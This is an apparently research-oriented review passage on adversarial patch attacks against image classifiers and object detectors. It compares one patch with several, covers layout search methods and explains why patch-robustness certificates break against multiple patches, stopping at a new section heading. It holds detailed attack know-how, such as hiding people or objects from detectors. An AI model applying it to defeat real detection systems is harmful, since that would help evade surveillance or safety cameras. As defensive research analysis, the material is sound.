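In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) put printed patches on objects in an indoor scene and found that small differences in patch size can determine whether an attack works. YOLOv5's mean confidence in a bottle was 0.67 without a patch, 0.55 with a 4 cm square patch and almost zero with a 7 cm one. Its confidence in a tennis racket stayed at 0.86 with the 7 cm patch but fell to 0.09 with an 11 cm one. To check that the patches did not work merely by covering the object, they required that a random-noise patch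 of the same size leave confidence at least 0.3 higher than the adversarial patch did.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested how patch size affects FNC, a defence that limits unusually large feature values inside the detector. The patch had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels at every size, so a larger patch did not give the attacker more values to optimise. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide as usual (2.25 times the area), the defended detector did no better than an undefended one against an adaptive attack. This is plausible, since a larger patch affects more cells.

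### Distance from the object

A patch has less effect the farther it is from the object, because a detector scores each box mostly from nearby pixels. A larger patch can partly make up for the distance by reaching closer to the object and changing more pixels.

Lee and Kolter printed a patch that can suppress the detection of objects it doesn't touch. When they placed it at the side of the scene, it suppressed the detection of distant objects only after they enlarged it, and it still failed on those that YOLOv3 detected with high confidence.

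Schack and colleagues pasted the same kind of patch at many positions around the tennis racket. The patch stopped working once its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box, nearly a third of the width of a 720p video frame. That limit comes from one object in one scene, and it depends on patch size, object size and image resolution.

A patch on the object avoids this problem because it moves with the object. It also covers part of the object, which helps the attack. When the object moves away from the camera, the patch still covers the same share of it, but with fewer pixels. Niederhut simulated part of this effect by shrinking the video frames. The full-shirt pattern's success rate fell from 89% to 79% at half the original width and to 7% at a quarter.

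To put a patch on an object, the attacker has to reach it, and a patch meant to hide an object is usually designed to hide only the one it is on. A patch placed beside the objects doesn't require this access and can hide several of them at once, but its effect depends on where each object is. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian walking past a poster printed with the patch, then detect the same person a few steps later.

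## Are several patches stronger than one of the same total area?

Against image classifiers, several patches are probably stronger than one of the same total area if the attacker optimises them for the places they will occupy. In one test on about 37,000 photographs, dividing one patch into four raised the share that ResNet-50 misclassified from 89.6% to 98.5%. In comparable results for object detectors, one patch was stronger than several, but researchers had divided the patches without optimising them again, so these results are weak evidence of what a careful attacker could do.

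### More cells, less influence on each

A classifier might turn a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, spaced 32 pixels apart, each with a receptive field of 96 by 96 pixels. In each direction, a patch $w$ pixels wide overlaps the receptive fields of $(96+w)/32$ cells on average. That is 4 cells for a 32 by 32 patch and 3.5 for a 16 by 16 patch, so the larger patch reaches about 16 of the 49 cells and the smaller one about 12. Four 16 by 16 patches have the same total area as one 32 by 32 patch, but together they can reach about 48 cells, or all 49 if the attacker chooses the positions well.

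Dividing the patch triples the number of cells it can affect, but each of those cells has, on average, only a third as many patch pixels in its field. The number of pairs of a patch pixel and a cell it can affect is 9,216 in both layouts, because both replace 1,024 pixels and every pixel away from the image's edges lies in the fields of exactly nine cells.

| | One 32 by 32 patch | Four 16 by 16 patches |
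|---|---|---|
| Cells reached | 16 | 49 |
| Patch pixels in the field of each reached cell (average) | 576 | 188 |
| Share of that field | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Fall in score needed from each reached cell | 3.06 | 1 |

The last row assumes the toy classifier in which every clean cell adds 1 to a total of 49 and the attacker has to reduce the total to zero. With four patches, the attacker needs only a third of the effect on each affected cell, but each of those cells also has only a third as many patch pixels in its field. If a cell's score fell in proportion to the number of patch pixels in its field, the two layouts would be equally strong.

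Real cells don't respond in proportion to the number of patch pixels, so the comparison depends on how their response grows. Suppose the effect on a cell grows with the square root of that number, so that each added pixel matters less than the one before. If we treat every reached cell as average, the four patches lower the total by 75% more than the single patch does. If the effect instead grows with the square, perhaps because a patch must be large enough to show a convincing baseball, the four patches lower the total by only a third as much as the single patch does.

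Reach matters most when the network clips each cell's contribution to between −1 and 1, because the attacker then needs 25 of the 49 cells. A single patch that reaches only 16 cells can't succeed whatever its pattern, but four patches might.

The example exaggerates the difference between one patch and several for many ordinary networks. The receptive fields in the last layer of ResNet-50 are larger than the image, so a single patch anywhere can nominally affect every cell. But a pixel affects a cell most when it is near the centre of that cell's receptive field, so spreading the pixels out could still help, though less than in the example.

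### Classifiers: one, two and four patches

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on ResNet-50 with different numbers of patches, counting any wrong label as a success.

| Attack | Images | One patch | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific | ImageNet | 89.6% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
| Image-specific | CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Universal | ImageNet | 21.5% | 33.5% | 29.2% |
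| Universal | CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

The image-specific attack places the first patch at random, puts any further patches at mirror images of that position, and optimises the pixels for a single photograph. With four patches instead of one, its failure rate fell from 10.4% to 1.5% on ImageNet and from 49.8% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues probably kept the total area the same when they increased the number of patches. Their appendix states that the attacked region is fixed regardless of the number of patches, although their description of the set-up says that new regions are "added" to a first one of 32 by 32 pixels, which suggests that four patches replace four times as many pixels. The same three researchers describe the procedure more fully in the supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025), where they halve the area of the patch before adding a second one, and halve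 it again for four. The attack is almost certainly the same in both papers, because the success rates of the image-specific attack are identical to the last digit on both sets of images.

Results from the universal attack, which uses the 50 by 50 pixel "electric guitar" pattern from *ImageNet-Patch*, also suggest that the copies shrink as their number grows. On ImageNet, four copies did worse than two, which would be odd if four covered 20% of the image and two covered 10%.

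The image-specific result is therefore good evidence that dividing a patch helps at equal total area. The test used about 37,000 ImageNet photographs and 9,400 from CIFAR-10, too many for chance to explain the differences. But the attacker didn't choose the positions. A single patch may land far from an off-centre object, whereas mirroring its position puts other patches on the opposite side. This doesn't help when the first patch lands in a corner and the object is in the middle, because all the patches are then equally far from it. Some of the gain may come from having other patches when one is badly placed. Position mattered a great deal for single patches in the tests by Kimhi and colleagues, so a well-placed one might close part of the gap. An attacker with four patches could also choose better positions, and these figures don't show which attacker would gain more.

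The universal pattern worked better when split into smaller copies, although nobody had optimised it for that. Pintor and colleagues had optimised it at random positions, so a copy should work to some extent wherever it is placed. On ImageNet, four copies did worse than two, which fits the finding by Kimhi and colleagues that this pattern works less well when it is smaller. On CIFAR-10, four copies still did slightly better.

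Results from Gupta and colleagues also suggest that several patches are stronger than one for targeted attacks. On ResNet-50, their scattered rectangles produced the chosen label about twice as often as a single square of the same nominal area. But the two attacks use different search methods, so the spread of the pixels may not be the main reason.

### Cutting up, repeating or designing afresh

Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, write that the number of patches determines how potent an attack is. But the universal pattern did better with two copies than with four, so adding patches does not always strengthen an attack. The attack's strength also depends on what the patches contain.

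An attacker can use several patches in three basic ways. A Split attack divides one patch into pieces and spreads them out. A Mono-Multi attack repeats the same pattern at every position, and a Poly-Multi attack uses a different pattern at each.

For given positions and sizes, Poly-Multi includes the other two as special cases, since the attacker can make all the patterns identical or use the pieces of one picture. The best possible Poly-Multi attack is therefore at least as strong as the best attack of either other kind, although a search may fail to find it. In tests on satellite images and small everyday photographs, Poly-Multi beat the other two as well as single patches.

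The universal attack on ResNet-50 is Mono-Multi. The image-specific attack is apparently Poly-Multi, because the attacker optimises the pixels in all the regions for the photograph. Only this attack improved with every division on both sets of images.

Another test in *Saliuitl* shows how much depends on optimising a patch again after changing its shape. The researchers doubled the area of finished single patches and cut away half along the diagonal, leaving triangles with the original area. ResNet-50 misclassified 89.6% of ImageNet photographs with the square patches and 8.9% with the triangular ones. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 50.2% to 6.1%. The number of patches and their area hadn't changed, so the whole loss came from altering a pattern that worked only in its original form. Cutting a finished image-specific patch into four would probably cause a similar drop, which would show very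 little about whether four patches are weaker than one.

### Sixteen pixels, scattered or together

At the extreme, an attacker can divide a patch into single pixels. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compared this with a compact patch. The attacks replaced 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered anywhere in the image or packed into a square block. Pixels arranged in rows, columns or diagonals generally did worse than the block.

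They attacked two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN-base, and four models that match pictures with text: CLIP, AltCLIP, GroupViT and ALIGN. These four can act as classifiers by choosing the best match from captions such as "a photo of a banana". The attacker saw only the probabilities that the model returned. An evolutionary search kept a population of 300 candidate attacks and recombined the better ones for 100 rounds, using up to 30,000 queries per image. They attacked each model on 100 images that it had classified correctly before the attack.

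The table shows some of the targeted results.

| Model | Pixels replaced | Scattered | Square block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| CLIP | 16 | 68% | 50% |
| ALIGN | 4 | 57% | 58% |
| ALIGN | 9 | 64% | 71% |

Scattered pixels also worked better than a block on GroupViT, ResNet-50 and VAN-base. On AltCLIP, scattered pixels worked better with 4 and 9 pixels, and the block was slightly better with 16. The block was clearly better only on ALIGN. When any wrong label counted as a success, a 4 by 4 block fooled ALIGN on 99% of images. Even blocks with random colours and positions fooled it on 85%, close to the result for scattered pixels optimised by evolutionary search.

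With 100 images per model, chance could explain differences of a few points, such as those on AltCLIP at 16 pixels and ALIGN at 4, and possibly the seven-point difference on ALIGN at 9. The gap between 99% and roughly 85% is too wide to be due to chance, and the 18-point gap on CLIP probably is as well.

Botocan and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how each model processes an image. CLIP uses a vision transformer with 49 tokens, one for each 32 by 32 pixel square. Sixteen pixels at random positions fall into about 14 different squares on average, while a 4 by 4 block usually lies entirely inside one. Scattering therefore lets the attacker alter many more tokens. ALIGN uses a convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters. Enlarging the block from 2 by 2 to 3 by 3 pixels, the size of a filter, raised its targeted success by 13 points, while enlarging it further to 4 by 4 added only 3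 points.

The explanation fits CLIP and ALIGN, but not convolutional networks in general. ResNet-50 and VAN-base are also convolutional, and both were more vulnerable to scattered pixels. Botocan and colleagues attribute VAN-base's behaviour to its filters, which have gaps between the pixels they use, but this doesn't explain the ResNet-50 result.

Sixteen pixels that may go anywhere can also form a 4 by 4 block, so on every model the best scattered attack is at least as strong as the best block. The block won on ALIGN because the search did not find the best scattered attack within its 30,000 queries. Searching for a scattered attack was also harder, because it meant choosing 80 numbers (each pixel has two for position and three for colour), whereas a block needs 50 (two for its position and three for the colour of each pixel).

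Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, cover the ground between single pixels and one large patch. They fix the total number of pixels $\epsilon_0$ and let the size of the patches vary. Patches of $K_h$ by $K_w$ pixels then number

$$k = \frac{\epsilon_0}{K_h K_w}$$

An attacker with a budget of 224 pixels, or 0.4% of a 224 by 224 image, can change 224 single pixels, 56 squares of 2 by 2 pixels or 14 squares of 4 by 4. In one example, 56 of the 2 by 2 squares make ResNet-50 label a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, as a beetle.

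Attacks that change individual pixels depend on access to the image file, because a camera would blur a single printed dot into its surroundings. Botocan and colleagues changed pixels after the image had been resized for the model. These results support the view that spreading out a fixed total area often helps, but they don't show how finely an attacker using stickers should divide it.

### Dividing a patch on a person

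Dividing a patch appears to weaken the attack when the target is an object detector. Byrd Victorica and colleagues pasted two existing patches onto objects that YOLOv2 had found. One was the person patch by Thys and colleagues, and the other was a more natural-looking picture made with the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues. They compared a single patch at the centre of the object's box, covering 20% of the box, with two copies, each with half that area, placed diagonally opposite each other.

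| Patch | Images | One patch | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | INRIA | 80.9% | 51.4% |
| Thys and colleagues | Pascal VOC | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Naturalistic | INRIA | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| Naturalistic | Pascal VOC | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute the losses to having rescaled and moved finished patches without optimising them for the new layout. This is convincing because Thys and colleagues had optimised their patch for the centre of the box. Each of the two copies is off-centre and about 30% narrower than the original, so the test changes position and size as well as the number of patches.

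The naturalistic patch lost much less. On INRIA the difference amounts to 4 of the 288 test images. This may be because much of the patch's modest effect came from covering the person, which two patches can do as well as one. Testing a plain grey patch in both layouts would have shown whether that is so, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues report no such control.

*Saliuitl* also reports results for the naturalistic patch cut into a triangle of the same area, as it does for the classifier patches. The success rate fell to 19.8% on INRIA and 22.2% on Pascal VOC. Changing the shape of a single patch lowered its success rate more than dividing it in two did, which is another reason not to attribute the losses to the number of patches.

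The same paper reports that success rose to 62.2% on INRIA and 57.7% on Pascal VOC when every object in the image, instead of only one, carried a naturalistic patch. This doesn't test whether dividing a fixed area into several patches helps, because each added patch increases the total area and gives the attack another chance to make the detector drop a bounding box.

A fair test on a detector would optimise both layouts from the start. It would compare a single patch covering 20% of the box with two patches covering 10% each, with separate patterns, and let the attacker choose the positions in both cases. On classifiers, dividing the patch helped in attacks that were optimised for the layout, and such optimisation could also reverse the result for the person patch.

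### Near the object, but not always near each other

*DetectorGuard* argues that several patches near one object amount to a single larger patch, which is a reason to expect little from such a test. Whether the argument holds depends on the size of the object in the image. For a person whose box is 120 pixels wide and 300 tall, a budget of 20% of the box is 7,200 pixels, enough for two squares of 60 by 60. If the attacker puts them side by side, they form a 120 by 60 rectangle and are in effect one patch.

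If one square is at the person's shoulder and the other at the ankle below it, the smallest rectangle that contains both is 60 by 300 pixels, or half the box. If the squares are in diagonally opposite corners, the rectangle is the entire box. To treat the two squares as one patch, a defender would have to allow for a patch two and a half to five times as large as the area the attacker replaced.

The network doesn't necessarily process the two squares as one patch either. When one is at the top of the box and the other is at the bottom, the gap between them is 180 pixels. The smaller of the two receptive fields that Ren and colleagues report for Faster R-CNN is 171 pixels across, so no cell in that network's feature grid has a field that reaches both squares. With the larger field of 228 pixels, a cell's field can cover at most 48 rows of the two squares combined.

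The argument holds well for a distant person only 30 pixels tall, because the whole body fits easily inside one receptive field and any two patches on it are close together relative to the field's size.

Patches beside the object can be even farther apart. In the scene that Schack and colleagues tested, a patch affected the detection of a tennis racket from up to about 400 pixels away. Two patches on opposite sides of the racket could therefore be more than 800 pixels apart in the 1,280-pixel-wide video frame and both still be within range.

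Two patches on a large object are not necessarily stronger than one just because they remain separate. The trade-off is the same as for the cells of a classifier. The person in the example covers about 36 cells of YOLOv2's grid, which together have 180 candidate boxes. Patches at the shoulder and the ankle are close to more of those boxes than a single patch on the chest, but each has half as many pixels to lower the boxes' scores.

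## Why are several patches harder to optimise, and how is the search done?

An attacker can improve a patch's pixels step by step by following gradients. Its position is harder to optimise because a patch moves by whole pixels, and the gradients at its current position are little guide to how well it would work on the other side of the image. An attacker with one patch can try every position. Trying every layout soon becomes impossible with several patches, because the number of layouts grows exponentially with the number of patches, as Nemcovsky and colleagues point out.

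*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) represents an attack as a binary mask multiplied by a set of pixel values. Finding both is a mixed-integer problem, because the pixel values vary continuously but each mask entry must be 0 or 1. Standard gradient-based optimisers can't solve such a problem directly.

### Counting the layouts

A square patch of side $s$ has $n=(225-s)^2$ positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If $k$ patches of that size may overlap but not coincide, the number of layouts is

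$$\binom{n}{k} \approx \frac{n^k}{k!}$$

We divide by $k!$ because swapping two patches of the same size leaves the mask unchanged. The last column of the table is calculated for a computer that tests 1,000 layouts a second.

| Patches | Pixels replaced | Positions for each patch | Layouts | Time to test all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 37,249 | 37,249 | 37 seconds |
| Two of 32 by 32 | 2,048 | 37,249 | 694 million | 8 days |
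| Four of 16 by 16 | 1,024 | 43,681 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 million years |

These times are underestimates, because the attacker has to optimise the pixels in each layout before knowing how good it is. A coarser grid greatly reduces the number of layouts. If the four small patches can move only in steps of 16 pixels, each has 196 positions and there are about 60 million layouts. But the attacker then misses every good layout between the grid points.

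The best position for one patch depends on where the others are. Two patches that each work best on a dog's head may work poorly together, because they mostly disturb the same cells of the network's grid and leave the rest of the dog untouched. If the patches didn't interact, the attacker could find the best position for each one separately, testing only about 175,000 positions for all four.

### What the usual shortcuts give up

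Most attacks avoid this search by fixing part of the problem in advance. One option is to fix the positions and optimise only the pixels, which works well with gradients. The attacker then loses the gain from better positions, which for a single patch was often more than half of the attainable success.

Searching for the position too adds computation, even with a single pattern. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an attack on the vision of autonomous drones. The patch was less effective at fixed random positions than at positions found by searching. The best search reached a loss 42% lower, on average, than one that adjusted position and pattern jointly, but it took about 30 times as long because it restarted many times from random positions.

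The attacker can also fix the patches' content and search only for where to place them. One such attack on face recognition, mentioned by He and colleagues, moves and rotates real stickers. The search is much smaller, but the attacker can't adapt the pattern to its surroundings. This is a serious drawback for image-specific patches, which can stop working when moved by a single pixel.

Placing the patches symmetrically shrinks the search further. If the attacker places one 16 by 16 patch and three others at its mirror images across the image's two centre lines, only 105 × 105 = 11,025 layouts remain, fewer than for one 32 by 32 patch. Repeating the same pattern in all four patches also cuts the number of colour values to optimise from 3,072 to 768. Byrd Victorica and colleagues mirrored the positions in their image-specific attack. However, a symmetrical layout rarely suits an off-centre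 object.

*Sparse-RS* compares random search with a reinforcement-learning attack that can place several patches, but it tests that attack with only one. The attack's poor results don't show how well it would work with several.

He and colleagues search in two stages. The first chooses the location and shape of the patch, which may consist of separate parts, and the second optimises the pixels inside it. In the first stage, a penalty called group lasso favours masks made of whole groups of pixels, and each separate part must have a minimum area so that it can be printed. The weakness of this order is that the first stage selects a location using pixel values that the second stage then changes. He and colleagues concede that their method is less rigorous than an earlier one that optimises mask and pixels together, but report that its attacks are at least as strong.

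### A score for every position

Another approach replaces the yes-or-no choice of positions with numbers that can change gradually. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) lets each entry of the mask take values between 0 and 1 during the search and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{attack} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{binary} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{agg}$$

The first term measures how well the attack works. The second pushes each mask entry towards 0 or 1, and the third pulls the chosen pixels together into patches. The content of the patches is fixed, so the attacker optimises only the mask.

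Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, optimise the mask and the pixels together, for any number of patches. Their search keeps a score for every position a patch could take and repeats these steps:

1. Put patches at the $k$ positions with the highest scores.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Change the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.
4. For each possible position, add up the estimated benefit of including the pixels that a patch there would cover, and adjust the position's score accordingly.

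For patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the method uses 37,249 scores, however many patches the attacker uses. Instead of choosing among 694 million pairs of positions, it adjusts these scores using gradients. But the gradients may be misleading, because moving a patch changes the image abruptly.

The search also tends to get stuck, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the same $k$ positions ranked highest, so the patches don't move. If the mask stays the same for three rounds and the attack still fails, the method draws new random scores and continues from there.

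Zhong and Liu use two versions of step 3. The local version changes only the pixels under the current patches. The global version also changes pixels elsewhere, so that a suitable pattern is partly ready when a patch moves. They recommend running both, since the local version is better at refining a layout and the global one at exploring new layouts.

### Trimming a perturbation of the whole image

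Nemcovsky and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with an attack that may change every pixel by any amount and removing pixels until only patches of a chosen shape and number remain.

Before each round of trimming, the method optimises the current perturbation $\delta$ for 100 gradient steps. It then has to decide which pixels to keep. Ideally, it would try many masks, optimise the pixels afresh for each one and see which pixels belong to the most successful masks. That would take far too long, so the method keeps the current pixel values and gives each pixel $i$ the score

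$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{m:\,m_i=1}\big[\ell(h(x+m\odot\delta),\,y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. The score is the average loss over random masks $m$ that keep pixel $i$. Nemcovsky and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 masks, each made up of patches of the required shape.

The method next adds up the scores inside every possible patch and keeps the patch with the highest total. It sets the scores in that patch to zero, so that they are not counted again in an overlapping patch, and then picks the next patch. After trimming, it optimises the remaining pixels again.

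With a final budget of 224 pixels, the trimming takes up to nine rounds. The first round leaves 32,768 of the 50,176 pixels, and most later rounds halve the number. One such run needs about 9,000 evaluations of random masks and 1,000 gradient steps, far fewer than the number of possible layouts. The method then starts again with fewer rounds, so that pixels it removed earlier can be selected again.

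Scoring pixels by their average contribution can lead to a poor choice when patches work well only in certain combinations. Suppose that there are four candidate patches, A to D, and the attacker may keep two. The losses for the six pairs are:

| Pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The average loss over the three pairs that contain A is 7. The corresponding averages are 7 for C, 6 for D and 4.7 for B. The method would therefore keep A and C, which together give a loss of 7, although C and D together give 10.

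Nemcovsky and colleagues acknowledge the assumption behind this risk, which is that the loss depends mainly on individually important pixels rather than on groups that work together. They can't enforce this, but they reduce the error by trimming gradually, so that each round changes less. While optimising, they also switch off random pixels, in about the proportion that the next round will remove, so that the attack doesn't come to depend on any particular combination. The assumption is probably less accurate for large patches, where many pixels may have to form a texture together.

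They tested single pixels, 2 by 2 patches and 4 by 4 patches on ImageNet, using the same total number of pixels for each. On an ordinary ResNet-50, single pixels fooled the network on every image once the budget reached 128 pixels, and both patch sizes did somewhat worse. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, single pixels needed a budget of 224 to succeed on every image, and both patch sizes did much worse.

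Single pixels can form any layout of patches, so the result mainly shows that the search could handle the larger number of layouts. With 224 pixels, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁴ layouts of fourteen 4 by 4 patches, 10¹⁸⁸ layouts of fifty-six 2 by 2 patches and 10⁶²² layouts of single pixels. A poor search could easily have done worse with single pixels, as the evolutionary search by Botocan and colleagues did on ALIGN.

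The test is weaker evidence about stickers, because its largest patch was 4 by 4 pixels and there was no single patch of, say, 15 by 15 pixels to compare with the fourteen small ones. Nemcovsky and colleagues describe their method as the first to optimise the locations and contents of several patches simultaneously, though Zhong and Liu's method also does this.

### Searching without gradients

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches over even more variables, namely the shape, location, number and content of the patches, and uses no gradients. This suits an attacker who can only query the model, but gradient-free methods usually work poorly when they have thousands of values to adjust. *IMPACT* therefore encodes the whole attack in a much shorter list of numbers.

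A simple encoding of this kind might describe each patch as a coloured disc, with two numbers for its centre, one for its radius and three for its colour. Four discs would then take 24 numbers instead of the 3,080 needed for four freely coloured squares and their positions. The copied rectangles in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* need four numbers each.

The first phase of IMPACT uses differential evolution to search for the mask and the content together. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate attacks, each written as a list of numbers. In its standard form, it makes a new candidate from three existing ones, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

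$$v = a + F\,(b-c)$$

The factor $F$ sets the size of the change. The method mixes $v$ with a fourth candidate and keeps the result if it does better than that candidate. Early in the search the candidates differ widely, so the changes are large. As the population gathers around good solutions, the differences shrink, so the search automatically becomes finer.

The second phase refines only the content, using an evolutionary strategy, which typically tries random variations of the current solution and moves towards the ones that work best. A separate algorithm merges scattered regions into contiguous patches with irregular outlines, because dozens of fragments would be hard to print and stick on an object.

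Yang and colleagues report that IMPACT clearly outperforms several leading attacks, and take this as evidence for optimising all the factors together. A smaller experiment also supports this. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes a patch meant to fool both ordinary and infrared cameras. Searching for its position as well as its shape raised the success rate against YOLOv3 from 73.3% to 83.3%. The patch became more effective on infrared images, lowering AP by 88% instead of 74%, but less effective on ordinary ones, lowering AP by 94% instead of 99%.

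Letting the search choose a patch's shape may help less than expected. *BadPatch* (2024) reports that square patches of random noise were more effective than irregular ones of the same size, and concludes that strong irregular patches are harder to design. The noise was not optimised, so the comparison shows only that those particular outlines were worse for covering an object. It does not show that free choice of shape is a disadvantage, because a search that can choose any outline can also choose a square.

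### The best possible attack and the one a search finds

Write $V(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest loss that any pattern can reach with any mask in the allowed set $\mathcal{M}$. If the masks for several patches include all those for one patch, then

$$V(\mathcal{M}_{one}) \le V(\mathcal{M}_{several})$$

Four 16 by 16 patches meet this condition when compared with one 32 by 32 patch, provided they are allowed to touch. But the loss $S(\mathcal{M})$ that a real search reaches is at most $V(\mathcal{M})$ and often lower, so $S(\mathcal{M}_{several})$ may be lower than $S(\mathcal{M}_{one})$. With the same number of steps, a search over the 10¹⁷ layouts of four patches may well end with a worse attack than a search over the 37,249 positions of one.

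Whether this happens depends partly on how the patches combine. Suppose that a tenth of all positions are vulnerable and the attacker places four patches at random. If one patch in a vulnerable position is enough, 34% of layouts succeed, compared with 10% for a single patch, so the search is easier. If all four must be in vulnerable positions, only one layout in 10,000 succeeds. For the same total area, each patch is smaller, so one alone is less likely to be enough.

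An attacker using four patches can avoid doing worse than with one by first finding the best single patch they can, cutting it into four adjoining squares, and then accepting only changes that raise the loss. This works only if the smaller patches are allowed to touch and can fit together to form the original.

Zhong and Liu's results show how much the choice of search method can matter. They attacked three versions of the classifier ResNet-34 with two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, using 500 photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that each version still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

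| Search | Ordinary training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on 10 by 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.0% | 86.2% | 81.6% |
| Random search | 13.0% | 27.8% | 64.0% |
| Zhong and Liu, local version | 4.6% | 10.6% | 35.8% |
| Zhong and Liu, global version | 6.4% | 33.0% | 73.2% |

On the classifier trained on patches, accuracy under attack ranged from 35.8% to about 73% depending on the search, with the same patch budget and number of patches. Testing with only the global version would have made the classifier look about twice as robust as it did under the strongest search. A better search might lower accuracy further, so 35.8% is only an upper limit on the classifier's robustness.

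Random search tends to fall behind as the number of choices grows. When Zhong and Liu attacked small CIFAR-10 images by changing scattered pixels, random search did slightly better than their method on only one type of classifier, and only when the attack could change just a few pixels. When more pixels could be changed, their method was ahead, until both succeeded on nearly every image.

The choice of search method can also affect a comparison of one patch with several. Zhong and Liu also attacked the classifier trained on scattered pixels with a single 14 by 14 patch, which has 196 pixels, compared with 200 in the two smaller patches. With random search, accuracy was 28.3% for one patch and 27.8% for two. With the local version of their own method, it was 15.4% for one and 10.6% for two. The gap with their method is about 24 of the 500 images, so chance could account for some of it. At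 least one of the figures is also wrong, because no whole number of images out of 500 gives 28.3%. Still, anyone who had used only random search would have concluded that dividing the patch made no difference to this classifier.

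## Why do proofs of robustness to one patch fail against several?

Most proofs of robustness to patches assume that the attacker uses only one. A second patch usually breaks the argument because either the attacker can change enough votes to overturn the winning class's lead, or no single mask covers everything the attacker changed. Researchers have extended some of these proofs to two patches, but the new proofs need more computation, hold for fewer images or give weaker guarantees.

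### What a certificate claims

A certificate is a claim about one image and one defended model. It guarantees that no patch within a stated size, shape and number can change the model's correct output, whatever the patch contains and wherever the attacker puts it. In symbols,

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)$$

where $D$ is the defended model, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every image that the attacker could make from $x$. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

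Attack tests set only an upper limit on a model's robustness, while certified accuracy sets a lower limit. Xiang and colleagues tested their defence PatchCleanser by attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The defended model classified 77.2% correctly when the attack tried one position per image, and 69.9% when it tried ten positions and ran for longer. No attack within the threat model can lower accuracy below the certified 63.6%.

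The proof requires the correct label, so developers can certify only labelled test images. For new photographs, certified accuracy is an estimate of how often the defence would hold, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim to guarantee that the defence will hold for any particular one. An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof can fail even when no attack would succeed.

These proofs depend on the assumed shape of the patch as well as the number of patches. On 500 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image. Its certified accuracy fell to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, including long thin strips.

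Certified recovery guarantees the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is weaker and guarantees only that a successful attack triggers a warning. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes two main approaches to recovery, voting and masking.

### Counting the votes that a patch can change

A voting defence classifies many small parts of the image separately and returns the most common label. Suppose each vote comes from a vertical band 19 pixels wide, with everything outside it hidden. An image 224 pixels wide then gives 224 votes, because the band can start at any column, wrapping around from the right edge to the left.

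A patch $p$ pixels wide touches $p+w-1$ bands of width $w$. A 32-pixel patch therefore affects $32+19-1=50$ votes, and the other 174 stay exactly as they were. In the worst case, all 50 move from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, state the general condition for a certificate as

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $m$ is the largest number of votes that the attacker can affect. If the vote is 165 to 59, the winner still leads by 115 to 109 after losing 50 votes. At 160 to 64 it could lose by 110 to 114, so the proof fails.

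If no band overlaps more than one patch, the votes affected by each patch add up. The total patch area is nearly the same throughout the table. The last column assumes that every vote not cast for the winner goes to a single rival.

| Patches | Votes affected | Lead required | Votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 32 pixels wide | 50 | more than 100 | 163 |
| Two, 22 pixels wide | 80 | more than 160 | 193 |
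| Three, 18 pixels wide | 108 | more than 216 | 221 |
| Four, 16 pixels wide | 136 | more than 272 | impossible |

Four patches affect so many votes because their combined width is 64 pixels, compared with 32 for the single patch, and because each patch affects 18 more bands than its width in pixels. Certification would require a lead of more than 272 votes, but there are only 224, so the method can't certify any image against four such patches.

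Four patches stacked in the same columns would affect only 34 votes, but a certificate has to hold for every layout the threat model allows.

Narrower bands would make the certificate possible again. With bands 5 pixels wide, four 16-pixel patches affect 80 votes, so the certificate needs a lead of more than 160, which is achievable. But each vote then depends on only about 2% of the image, so the classifier is likely to make many more mistakes. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by using vision transformers, which work well on largely hidden images. Its guarantee still covers only changes within one contiguous region.

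The condition is also pessimistic. A real attacker could overturn the result only by turning nearly all the affected votes towards the same wrong label, even though each band shows only part of a patch. The lead required in the last row is impossible, so this proof can't work for four patches, but the classifier might still withstand them.

### Hiding the patch with masks

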